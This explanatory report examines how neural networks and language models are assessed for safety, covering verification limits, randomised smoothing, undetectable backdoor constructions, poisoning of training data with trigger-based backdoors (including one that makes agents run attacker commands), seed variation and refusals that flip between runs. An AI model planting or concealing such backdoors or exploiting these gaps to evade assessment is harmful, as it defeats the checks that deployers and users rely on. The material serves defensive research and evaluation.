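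Language models are far outside this range. The two transformers in the ViT benchmark have only two or three layers. Kaulen and colleagues report that the benchmark's proposers made them shallow and narrow, and replaced a standard normalisation step, because transformers are hard to verify. The largest K2-Horizon model has about five million times as many parameters as the bigger of the two, and about 2,700 times as many as VGGNet16. Faster verifiers would not be enough, because nobody knows how to write "never helps to plan a burglary" as a set of inequalities on output numbers. A language model also runs once for each token it generates, so even a precise property of its answers would have to hold across hundreds of runs, each depending on the tokens already picked.

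A certificate also depends on the software that produced it. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but checking a claimed proof is harder. Competition organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. When tools disagree, the one reporting a violation must supply a valid counterexample, so a false proof can go unnoticed if no tool finds a counterexample. An AI coding assistant wrote the 2026 runner-up, vibecheck, over two months under its developers' direction. Its score is evidence that it works, but a safety case would also require checking the code.

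Rounding is a further problem because many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, whereas a deployed network rounds at every step. Ladner and colleagues tightened the 2026 rules so that a violation visible only within a tolerance of 0.0001 no longer counts as disproof of another tool's proof. They accept that verdicts very close to the boundary can still depend on how a particular machine does the calculation. An assessor should therefore ask for a proof that holds with some margin, or for a verifier that accounts for rounding.

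### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the network on each, and returns the most common class. It doesn't require analysing the network's formula, so it works for any classifier that can be run often enough. Cohen and colleagues proposed the standard version in 2019.

The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ in every input number. Let p be the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the most common class, and suppose p is above one half. The smoothed system then keeps the same answer for every change to the input shorter than

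R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. A normally distributed quantity has about a 90% chance of being less than 1.28 standard deviations above its mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

The formula comes from a worst case in which 90 per cent of the cloud of noisy copies around an input lies in the region where the network gives the most common class. An attacker who changes the input moves the whole cloud. The region loses the largest share of the cloud when its boundary is flat, at right angles to the move, and 1.28σ from the cloud's original centre. The cloud must then move 1.28σ before half of it is across the boundary. A region of any other shape that starts with 90 per cent of the cloud keeps at least as much of it after the same move, so the majority holds up to that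 distance for any network.

Because p has to be estimated from samples, the certificate is statistical. If the network assigns the same class to all of 1,000 noisy copies, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9 per cent confidence, and the radius for σ = 0.5 is 1.23. If it does so for 100,000 copies, the radius is 1.91, so a hundred times as much work increases the radius by only about half. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also hides more of the input and makes wrong answers more likely.

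The certificate applies only to the smoothed system, not to the network inside it, so a product that runs the network once per input doesn't have the guarantee. It shows that small changes to the input don't change the answer, not that the answer is right. The size of a change is its total length. If a change of length 0.64 is spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers of a small image with values from 0 to 1, each number changes by about 0.012, which is hardly visible. But changing a single number from 0 to 1 has length 1, which is outside the certificate, as are most stickers and rotations. Gaussian noise can't be added directly to words, so smoothing for text needs another kind of noise and another measure of distance.

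### Why no verifier is fast on every network

Deciding whether some permitted input makes a ReLU network produce a forbidden output is an NP-complete problem. A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and here the proof is the input itself. NP-complete problems are those in NP that are at least as hard as all the others. No known method solves all of them without work that, in the worst case, grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, credits the analysis of this problem to Katz and colleagues (2017) and to Sälzer and Lange (2021).

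Robustness certification is co-NP-complete. If a network is not robust, a single counterexample proves it, but if it is robust, there may be no short proof.

The argument for hardness turns logic puzzles into networks. A puzzle consists of clauses such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and a solution must satisfy all of them. Wurm builds a network with one input per variable. For each clause, a few ReLU units output 1 if the inputs satisfy it and 0 if they don't, and the last unit adds up the results. With n variables and m clauses, the network needs only 4n + 2m + 1 units beyond the inputs. Its output can reach m exactly when the puzzle has a solution, and allowing inputs other than 0 and 1 doesn't raise the maximum. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

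Some other useful properties are no harder to check than this. For example, a lender may need to show that a risk score never falls when a risk factor rises. Wurm shows that checking this is also co-NP-complete, so an existing verifier can do it by comparing two copies of the network.

Looking for backdoors is harder. In Wurm's formulation, the assessor knows which parts of the input a trigger would overwrite, such as a patch of pixels, and which values each part can take. The assessor must decide whether some filling of the patch forces a chosen class on every permitted input. Even if someone revealed the right filling, confirming that it works on all of those inputs would already be a co-NP-complete problem. There may also be many fillings to try. Nine black-or-white pixels have 512, and a hundred have about 10³⁰.

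This combination of "there is a trigger" and "for all inputs" puts the problem one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes in which each level adds one more alternation between "there is" and "for all". Wurm proves that trigger detection is complete for the second level. A scanner that is always right therefore needs more than polynomially many robustness checks, unless the hierarchy collapses, which most complexity theorists doubt. Wurm's definition doesn't quite match the everyday meaning of a backdoor. It includes networks that always output the chosen class and excludes a planted trigger that works on 99 per cent of inputs.

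Checking a network against faults in its stored parameters, such as those caused by Rowhammer attacks or imprecise analogue chips, leads to another complexity class, ∃ℝ, which contains NP and may be larger. If only the input is unknown, the weights are fixed numbers, and the problem is linear as long as no unit switches. If the weights are unknown too, unknowns multiply each other, and the problem becomes one of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. ∃ℝ is the class for such problems. Wurm proves that fault checking is ∃ℝ-complete even for networks with no ReLUs, although questions about their inputs are easy. Narrowing the tolerance for each weight doesn't remove the hardness. His proof needs many uncertain weights, some of them used in two places, and the complexity of checking for a fault in a single weight is still unknown.

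The paper is a September 2026 preprint. Wurm discloses that a language model proposed some of the definitions and drafted arguments, and says he checked every proof himself.

These results concern the worst case, and some instances are easy. Checking the function f on the range from 0 to 1 took one line, because no unit could switch. A network trained on photographs doesn't usually encode a difficult logic puzzle, and a narrow input range keeps many of its units always on or always off. Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, as the proposers did for one of the two ViT networks. However, Wurm cites a 2026 result by Soltanalian that, under a standard assumption, adding small random noise to all the weights doesn't make exact verification fast on average, so hard cases don't only arise from rare, exact choices of weights. An assessor also cannot count on an easy instance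 when the supplier is hostile, because the supplier chooses the parameters.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies the case of a hostile supplier. In its example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key, which lets it get any application approved by altering it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount. A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows at most polynomially, can tell the tampered classifier from an honestly trained one. A search of unlimited length might still succeed.

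The paper gives three constructions.

| Construction | What the supplier tampers with | Assumption | Access that still doesn't reveal the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signatures | Any finished classifier | One-way functions exist | Queries to the classifier |
| Random Fourier features | The random numbers used in training | Certain lattice problems are hard | All parameters and the training data |
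| Random ReLU features | The random numbers used in training | The planted clique problem is hard | All parameters and the training data |

The first uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with a public key. The supplier adds a check to the classifier that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature, and changes the output if the signature is valid. An assessor who can only send inputs would have to forge a signature to see any difference. Forgery is infeasible if one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and nearly all of cryptography relies on them. Seeing some inputs that trigger the change doesn't help anyone make new ones. An assessor who can read the parameters might notice the added check, but still couldn't feasibly find an input that triggers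 it.

Further training may not remove such a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to convert any network into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that computes the same function but has zero gradient for every loss. Gradient descent therefore does not change the new network.

The other two constructions resist detection even by an assessor with complete access. They concern networks with one hidden layer, whose hidden weights are random and fixed, so training sets only the output weights. In the Fourier version, each hidden unit computes the cosine of a randomly weighted sum of the inputs. The supplier runs the correct algorithm on the correct data but draws the random weights from a doctored distribution. Adding the secret key to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses the cosine's sign and therefore the network's decision. Telling the doctored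 weights from correctly drawn ones is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers relies on these problems. The same key works on every input, which is a weakness for the attacker because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can copy the key.

This limits what an efficient verifier can certify. Suppose an honest training method of this kind always produced robust networks. The tampered version of such a network would have an adversarial example near every input, so a sound verifier could not certify it. If the verifier were also efficient, it could not distinguish the tampered networks from the honest ones, so it would fail to certify almost all the honest ones too.

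The proofs that hold against an assessor with full access cover a kind of network that few people deploy, because developers normally train all the layers. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor planted in the random starting weights would survive such training. The signature construction applies to any classifier, but it hides the backdoor only from assessors without access to the parameters. Together, these results show that it may be impossible for any test to clear a network from an untrusted source. They don't show that backdoors in today's language models are undetectable.

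### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender who can't rely on detecting a backdoor can try to make it useless. One way is to check that the supplier trained the network correctly, using random numbers that the client provides. This blocks the two constructions that tamper with randomness, but it takes much more computation than ordinary training, and it doesn't help a client who also depends on the supplier to design the training. Another way is smoothing, which averages a classifier's outputs over noisy inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this removes the effect of any change much smaller than the noise, however maliciously someone built the classifier. But the defender has to know roughly how large the trigger is, and a supplier who knows the noise level can prepare a larger trigger.

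*Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, the 2024 follow-up by Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, proves that queries alone are sometimes enough to remove a backdoor without detecting it. The guarantee depends on the structure of the true answers, not on any property of the suspect model. The proof draws on random self-reducibility, an idea from cryptography.

Suppose, for example, that the true answer is a weighted sum of the inputs, in arithmetic where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. To get the answer for x, the user draws a random r, asks the model about x + r and about r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each query on its own is random, so a trigger hidden in x never reaches the model. If the model is wrong on 1 per cent of random inputs, the difference is wrong at most 2 per cent of the time, and repeating the procedure and taking the majority answer makes errors rarer.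 The method needs a known mathematical relation between the true answers at different inputs, and none is known for deciding whether an email is fraudulent or a piece of code is safe.

### Reconstructing a backdoor planted through labels

The 2022 constructions require the attacker to control the parameters or the random numbers. Many attackers control only some of the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, preprint, October 2026) argues that these attackers cannot get the same protection.

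The attacker's secret in this setting is the trigger rule, which decides for every input whether the backdoor fires. The rule can be as simple as the presence of one word, or it can cover a whole style of writing, which has too many examples to block one by one. The attacker labels examples according to the rule and relies on training to produce a network that follows it on new inputs. If this works, the training procedure has learned the rule from labelled examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and get a network that recognises triggers about as accurately as the attacker's does. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker cannot install it through labels and the defender cannot reconstruct it.

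The proof makes several assumptions:

- The defender can read all the parameters and everything the model receives in use, and knows the training procedure apart from the rule.
- The network computes the rule itself, without consulting an outside service.
- The rule affects training only through the labels. The attacker doesn't use it to choose the starting parameters or random numbers, or to optimise individual poisoned inputs, and the poisoned inputs come from the same distribution as those on which the backdoor has to work.
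- The defender has at least as many correctly labelled examples from that distribution, with and without the trigger, as the attacker used.

To get a more general bound on the number of examples, Kaneko also assumes that the rule fits in a network of moderate size and that the defender can train one efficiently.

He tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023 as inputs. Under an easy rule, the backdoor fired if the number at one secret position was 512 or more. Under a hard rule, it fired if a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, wrapped around at 1,024, was 512 or more. With 10,000 triggered examples of the easy rule, the attackers' models followed it on new inputs with an accuracy of 0.86 to 0.94, and the defenders' models reconstructed it with an accuracy of 0.85 to 0.93. For the hard rule, both sides stayed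 at about 0.5, which is chance. The attackers' models had memorised much of their training data, with an accuracy of 0.82 to 0.87, but couldn't apply the hard rule to new inputs. For three text backdoors from earlier research, the two sides' average accuracies differed by at most 0.02.

The experiments fit the theory, but in the main ones the defender received correctly labelled triggers, which are usually the hardest thing to get. When Kaneko used an existing trigger-search tool instead, reconstruction worked for simple rules but failed in most runs when the rule required ten separate strings to appear together.

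Reconstruction is also a different task from detection. Kaneko states that his results don't cover detecting a backdoor, producing a first trigger, or removing the behaviour. An assessor who receives an unfamiliar model has no triggered examples and may not know there is anything to look for. After an incident, however, investigators may have collected enough triggered inputs to train a filter that catches the rest. The fewer poisoned examples an attack needs, the fewer triggered inputs they have to collect.

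The result doesn't contradict Goldwasser and colleagues, whose backdoors enter through the parameters or the random numbers. Kaneko also points to a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues that writes cryptographic functions into a transformer's weights, so the danger extends beyond networks with one hidden layer. A developer who trained a model on web text with trusted code and hardware can use Kaneko's argument if poisoned labels are the concern. The argument doesn't cover finished parameters downloaded from an unknown supplier, who could have inserted a backdoor by any of the other routes.

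## Repeated training runs and tests on shifted data

Verifiers cannot yet handle large networks, so assessors rely mostly on tests. They usually set aside part of the collected data before training and measure the network's accuracy on it afterwards. Because the held-out data come from the same source as the training data, a good score shows only that the network is accurate on data from that source. Frei and colleagues proved, for artificial data, that a network can score well on such a test and still have a severe weakness. Training experiments show how much real networks with the same score can differ on other data.

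Researchers train several networks with the same data, architecture and settings, changing only the random seed. They compare the networks on held-out data and then on a stress test, which uses data that differ from the training data in some relevant way. If the networks agree on the held-out data but disagree on the stress test, their behaviour on the new data depends partly on chance, and a developer cannot tell from the held-out score which of these behaviours their network has.

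### Fifty image classifiers from one recipe

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues named this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2022; preprint 2020), though the idea is older. They trained fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. All fifty did almost equally well on ordinary ImageNet test images. The team then tested them on the same kind of images with added blur or pixelation, or altered contrast or brightness. According to D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, accuracy on some of these tests varied between copies by orders of magnitude more than on the ordinary images. A copy's result on one kind of corruption was also a poor guide to its result on another, so one such test was not enough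 to identify the best copy.

Another experiment used ten networks, trained with different random seeds, that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. When tested on images from a type of camera missing from the training data, the networks differed more in accuracy than expected from the standard test. A clinic that replaces its cameras could therefore see a drop in accuracy that it would have avoided with a network trained from a different seed.

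This can happen without new equipment. In a similar experiment with photographs of skin conditions, overall accuracy was stable across seeds, but accuracy for particular skin types varied. A clinic whose patients have a different mix of skin types from the test set could get a noticeably better or worse network depending on the seed.

### Six copies of one speech model

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, ran the experiment on Granite-Speech-2B, a recently released model that turns speech into text. They fine-tuned about 53 million of its parameters on 460 hours of LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobook recordings. All six runs started from identical parameters, so the seed could change only the order of the training examples and the pattern of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

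The measure is word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. The gap between the best and worst of the six copies was 0.04 percentage points on held-out LibriSpeech recordings and 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers.

The copy with the lowest error rate on LibriSpeech had the highest on Common Voice. The LibriSpeech score therefore didn't help in choosing a copy for Common Voice, but this result doesn't show that a better held-out score makes a copy worse elsewhere. With six copies, it would happen by chance one time in six, and a spread of 0.04 points is too small to rank them reliably.

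Common Voice is also harder, so its error rates may vary more simply because they are higher. To check this, Ginjala and colleagues divided the standard deviation across seeds by the average error rate on each test. The result was 1.1 per cent on the easier LibriSpeech recordings, 4.7 per cent on the harder ones and 18.6 per cent on Common Voice. They conclude that the increase in variation is partly due to difficulty but mostly due to the change of source.

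They mainly wanted to know whether the model serves different groups of speakers equally well. On Fair-Speech, a set of 26,471 recordings labelled with speakers' ethnicity, age and other traits, Black speakers had the highest error rate, which varied by 4.68 points across the six seeds. The usual error bar, which comes from resampling the test recordings of a single run, was only 1.76 points wide. A larger test set would not have reduced the variation across seeds. When the team enlarged a test of accents from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, the error bar on the ratio between the worst and best groups' error rates became nine times narrower, but the ratio's standard deviation across seeds barely changed, from 1.27 to 1.22.

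The team also varied a design choice, how strongly the model compresses audio before processing it. In nine runs that combined three seeds with three compression levels, the seed accounted for 85.3 per cent of the variation in the gap between ethnic groups, and compression for 8.3 per cent. But compression accounted for 87.5 per cent of the variation in the gender gap and 90.8 per cent in the age gap. A developer who compared two compression levels using one run each could easily have mistaken a difference in ethnic fairness that came from the seed for an effect of compression.

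Switching off dropout left 78 per cent of the seed's effect on the ethnic gap, so the order of the training examples is probably the main cause. The order of arithmetic on the graphics processor (GPU), which the team didn't control, may also contribute.

The study covers only the fine-tuning of one family of models in English. Training from scratch would probably produce a larger spread, because it also randomises the starting parameters. Six runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, and Ginjala and colleagues treat their calculations of how many seeds a study needs as accurate to within an order of magnitude.

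### When one method seems better than another

Seed variation also makes it harder to show that one training method beats another. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, collected standard deviations across seeds from earlier studies of medical imaging. On scores that run from 0 to 1, these ranged from 0.002 to 0.024, and they took 0.01 as typical. They then added the variation to the usual statistical comparison of two methods, A and B:

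variance of the difference = sampling variance + δ_A² + δ_B²

Here δ is the standard deviation across seeds for each method. The sampling variance shrinks as the test set grows, but the two seed variances do not. If δ is 0.01 for both methods, the standard deviation of the difference cannot fall below about 0.014. If one method leads by 0.01, there is about a 24 per cent chance that the other is really better, even with an unlimited test set. For image segmentation, Sanchez and colleagues advise studies with fewer than 100 test cases to look for a lead of more than 0.04.

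This is a simulation, and its estimates of δ come from test sets of only 16 to 188 cases. Sanchez and colleagues expect overall variation to be smaller on larger sets, although it may remain substantial within subgroups. The extra terms also matter only for claims about methods. A hospital choosing between two finished networks can find out which works better on its own patients by testing both on a large enough sample of them.

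### Shortcuts

Two copies can reach the same score by using different features of the data. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues described shortcut learning, in which a network learns a rule that works on standard test data but fails under more demanding conditions. The rule typically depends on a feature that happened to accompany the right answer in the training data.

In one medical example, networks predict acute kidney injury from electronic health records. These records contain physiological signals, such as blood results, and operational signals, which reflect how the hospital works, such as when staff order a test. If doctors order extra tests when they already suspect kidney trouble, the order predicts the illness. That prediction fails in a hospital with different routines, and it adds little to what the doctors already suspected. D'Amour and Heller report that their team's training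 recipe did not determine how much a network relied on each type of signal.

An assessor has to change the inputs to expose a shortcut, because held-out data come from the same hospital and contain the same coincidence. Some changes, such as rewording a question or reordering the options in a multiple-choice test, should not affect the answer. If they do, the network depends on something irrelevant. Other changes, such as deleting the picture that a question asks about, should reduce accuracy to chance. If the network still beats chance, it must be using clues in the wording or something it memorized in training, and its original score overstated how well it reads pictures. The merged K2-Horizon model had trouble with unfamiliar harness formats, which shows that changes of presentation can also matter for a large language model.

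An assessor can also vary one input and compare the output with expert knowledge. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) used the records of 85,432 men treated for prostate cancer to predict whether a patient would be alive ten years later. Doctors expect survival to stay level or fall as the cancer stage rises, all else being equal. A neural network and a model built from decision trees, trained on the same data, both broke this rule in different ways. The two models were of different types, so this wasn't a seed experiment, but it shows the same gap between fitting the data and meeting a requirement.

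Vallon and colleagues then asked clinicians which predictions should only rise or only fall as a given input increases, and built these requirements into the training of tree-based models as constraints. The constrained models met the requirements without losing performance. This works when experts can state a requirement as precisely as "survival must not rise with stage". It is much harder for a general-purpose language model, because most of what users want from it cannot be written as a constraint on one input.

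### Whether scale and more varied data close the gap

Developers often reply that these are problems of small networks trained on narrow data. Ginjala and colleagues found some support for this. When they expanded the training set from 460 to 960 hours by adding more varied recordings, the seed's influence shrank on most measures. The seed had caused more variation than compression did in 23 of 30 comparisons with the smaller set, but in only 6 with the larger one. A larger model, with 8 billion parameters, also varied less. Three copies differed by 0.06 points on LibriSpeech and 2.66 points on Common Voice. Three copies usually span a smaller range than six, but after a rough correction for this, the range on Common Voice is still about half that of the smaller model.

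In the same study, going from 100 to 460 hours of similar, clean recordings increased the seed's effect by a factor of 1.37. Training for three passes through the data instead of one also increased it. These results suggest that variety matters more than volume, but a separate test meant to distinguish the two gave no statistically significant result. The seed still had an effect at 960 hours, where it accounted for 70.7 per cent of the variation for accents on Common Voice.

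Earlier image experiments gave similar results. In one that D'Amour and Heller describe, researchers took a larger classifier pretrained on 300 million images and changed the seed only during fine-tuning. The copies' scores were again similar on ordinary images but differed on corrupted ones.

More varied training data helps most when it covers the conditions the network will meet. If a developer trains a speech recognizer on recordings with many accents, those accents are no longer a distribution shift. But the developer has to know which conditions to cover, and a broader training set makes it harder for an assessor to find test data that are new to the network. Repeating the whole of pretraining with several seeds would be extremely expensive for the largest language models, so the evidence on how much repeated runs differ comes mainly from smaller networks and from repeated fine-tuning.

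### Different answers from unchanged parameters

Even a single trained language model can give different answers to the same request. Much of this variation is deliberate, because the software usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, so the answer should be the same every time.

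For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab sent the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and there were further differences later in the text.

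The differences start with rounding. Computers store only a limited number of digits of most numbers, so the order in which they are added can change the sum. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 again gives 1,000. But adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A language model adds long lists of numbers in every layer, so these small differences can affect its final probabilities.

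The order changes because a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the GPU software divides up its sums differently depending on the size of the batch. The same request can therefore get a slightly different calculation when the server is busy, which the user cannot see or control. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, had attributed the varying order to how the GPU schedules parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab showed that this is not the usual cause, since a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gives exactly the same result each time.

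These differences change the most probable token only when two tokens are almost tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared the outputs of a model with half a billion parameters when it processed inputs singly and in batches of 32. The most probable token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions (0.19 per cent), all among the 4.3 per cent of positions where the top two tokens' scores were less than 0.05 apart. If changes occurred independently at this rate, about 85 per cent of 1,000-token answers would contain at least one. After the first change, the model continues from different text, so the rest of the answer can diverge too.

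The effect on test results depends on the test. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. With BF16, a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the combinations. On MATH500, it was 1.04 points. AIME has 30 problems, far fewer than MATH500, so a few changed answers shift its accuracy more. Reasoning models also write long answers, which leave more room for outputs to diverge. With the more precise 32-bit format, the standard deviation fell to zero on AIME and stayed below 0.4 points on the other tests shown for all four models.

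Thinking Machines Lab removed the variation by rewriting the GPU routines so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch. All 1,000 answers about Feynman then came out identical, but in a speed test with a smaller model, the time for 1,000 requests rose from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used program for running models, adopted the method. These routines can still give different results on different types of GPU. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) proposes a version that avoids this by using only standardised arithmetic operations.

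Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that with 384-token inputs, batches of 8 and 16 changed the gap between the top two scores at about 54 per cent of positions, but batches of 32 changed none. With 512-token inputs, no batch size they tried changed the gap. Someone who tested only 512-token inputs would wrongly conclude that the model always gives the same answer.

### Refusals that change between runs

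These small differences matter for security mainly if they can turn a refusal into a harmful answer. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested three small models with different batch settings at temperature 0. Automatic scoring suggested that 0.51 per cent of results on safety prompts changed. A manual review of 63 apparent changes found that only 17 were real, which lowered the estimated rate to about 0.16 per cent. Most of the others were refusals in different words that the scorer had misread.

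In a follow-up with 15 models, the rate ranged from zero to 2.39 per cent. Changes from answering to refusing were about twice as common as the reverse (159 against 81), so batching didn't generally make the models less safe. Kadadekar also reran 55 suspect cases from the first study on standard software, and 22 of them changed again. None changed with routines that keep the order of addition fixed. This is good evidence that batching caused those changes, though only one person reviewed the 63 cases.

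*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) reports much higher figures. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, five times each at temperature 0, and used another model to label every response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Between 4.9 and 12.0 per cent of the requests received different labels across the five runs. These figures are higher partly because a single deviating run out of five counts as a change, as does a shift from refusal to partial answer, and because some of the variation comes from the labelling model itself. Kadadekar's manual review removed almost three-quarters of the apparent changes, so Larsen's figures are not a reliable estimate of the rate of real changes.

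Deliberate randomness has a larger effect. At temperature 1, Larsen found that labels changed for 12.6 to 23.6 per cent of requests. For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the majority label 98.7 per cent of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3 per cent at temperature 1. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, while the few requests about self-harm were almost perfectly stable. One run per prompt may be enough to estimate an overall refusal rate, but it can easily miss an occasional harmful answer to a particular prompt.

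### What an assessor can conclude from one copy or one run

Differences between seeds don't undermine an assessor's results if the company uses the exact file that the assessor tested. They do mean that the held-out score is a poor substitute for tests on the new cameras, accents or document formats that the network will be used on. The results also don't carry over to the next version, even if the developer uses the same recipe. Recording the seed may not be enough to recreate the tested network. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites earlier studies which found that differences in low-level computation during training can cause about as much variation as a new seed. An assessor should therefore identify the tested file by its checksum and repeat the stress tests after every retraining.

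A developer who claims that a training method makes networks safer needs to show results from several seeds. Running several seeds is often practical for fine-tuning, even when it is impractical for pretraining. Ginjala and colleagues needed only one GPU for each of their main runs.

For a language model, the assessor also has to test the system as it will be deployed to users. Kadadekar recommends using the same software and batch settings as the live service. The number format and GPU type should match too. With a commercial service, an outside assessor usually can't check any of these. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that even with fixed seeds, thousands of responses from OpenAI's service contained occasional differences, concentrated at a few token positions.

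The number of repetitions should depend on how rare a failure the assessor needs to find. In the Feynman test, 8 of 1,000 answers took the less common path where the answers first diverged. If a harmful answer were that rare and each run were independent, an assessor would need to send the same prompt about 370 times for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Repeats sent at a quiet hour may all run in similar batches, so they can reveal less than the same number of independent runs. An attacker can keep sending the request at different times until the harmful answer appears.

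## Experiments that change the training data

Changing the random seed alters a network's behaviour by chance, but changing the training data can alter it in a direction somebody chose. To measure data sensitivity, researchers train models on datasets that differ in a known way and compare the results. They have added poisoned documents, bad advice on one narrow subject, and lists of numbers generated by another model.

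### A constant number of poisoned documents

Earlier work on poisoned pretraining data assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of it, such as 0.1 per cent. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the percentage matters. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data and trained every combination with three random seeds.

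The poison was meant to install a simple backdoor that makes the model write gibberish after a trigger. The team measured perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 after the trigger as a success. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.00016 per cent of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model and 0.0035 per cent of the 12 billion used to train the smallest. The backdoor worked about equally well in both, although the poisoned share differed by a factor of more than twenty.

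If 250 documents are enough at any model size, a larger dataset does not protect against the attack, and it includes more pages that an attacker could have written. If the attack instead needed 0.1 per cent of the data, larger models would be safer, because an attacker would have to place about 9 million documents of this length in the 15.1 trillion tokens used for the largest K2-Horizon model, compared with about 155,000 in the 13-billion-parameter model's training set.

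Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other backdoors. One made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. Its success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, with the share of poisoned examples ranging from 0.1 to 5 per cent. Another, installed during fine-tuning, made an 8-billion-parameter model comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely affected this backdoor.

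Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The speed depended on how the team had mixed in the poisoned data, but three mixtures were too few to show which kind makes the backdoor last longest.

The main result has limits. Producing gibberish is a much simpler behaviour than, say, stealing a user's files, though it is easy to measure straight after pretraining. The largest K2-Horizon model has 29 times as many parameters as the largest model tested. Souly and colleagues did not put their pretrained models through the later training stages that commercial models go through.

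### Whether later training removes the poison

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested fine-tuning in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. This poison has no trigger. They scored each model by how often it assigned a higher probability to a sentence favouring the chosen company than to the same sentence with the names swapped.

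When 0.1 per cent of the tokens were poison, the score rose by 18.6 percentage points in the smallest model and 19.0 in the largest. Fine-tuning on clean conversations reduced this rise to 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest, reductions of about 60 and 86 per cent respectively.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite size trend in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, again with 0.1 per cent poison, and then used only clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer through typed commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, it fired at least once in 32 attempts on 13.1 per cent of prompts for the smallest model, 51.9 per cent for the middle one and 92.7 per cent for the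 largest.

The figure of 92.7 per cent could come from an agent that usually doesn't respond to the trigger. If all prompts were equally susceptible, a success rate of about 8 per cent per attempt would produce it. Even that rate would be serious for an agent that many people use every day. Without the trigger, the models almost never produced the command, and their scores on ordinary tests matched those of clean models.

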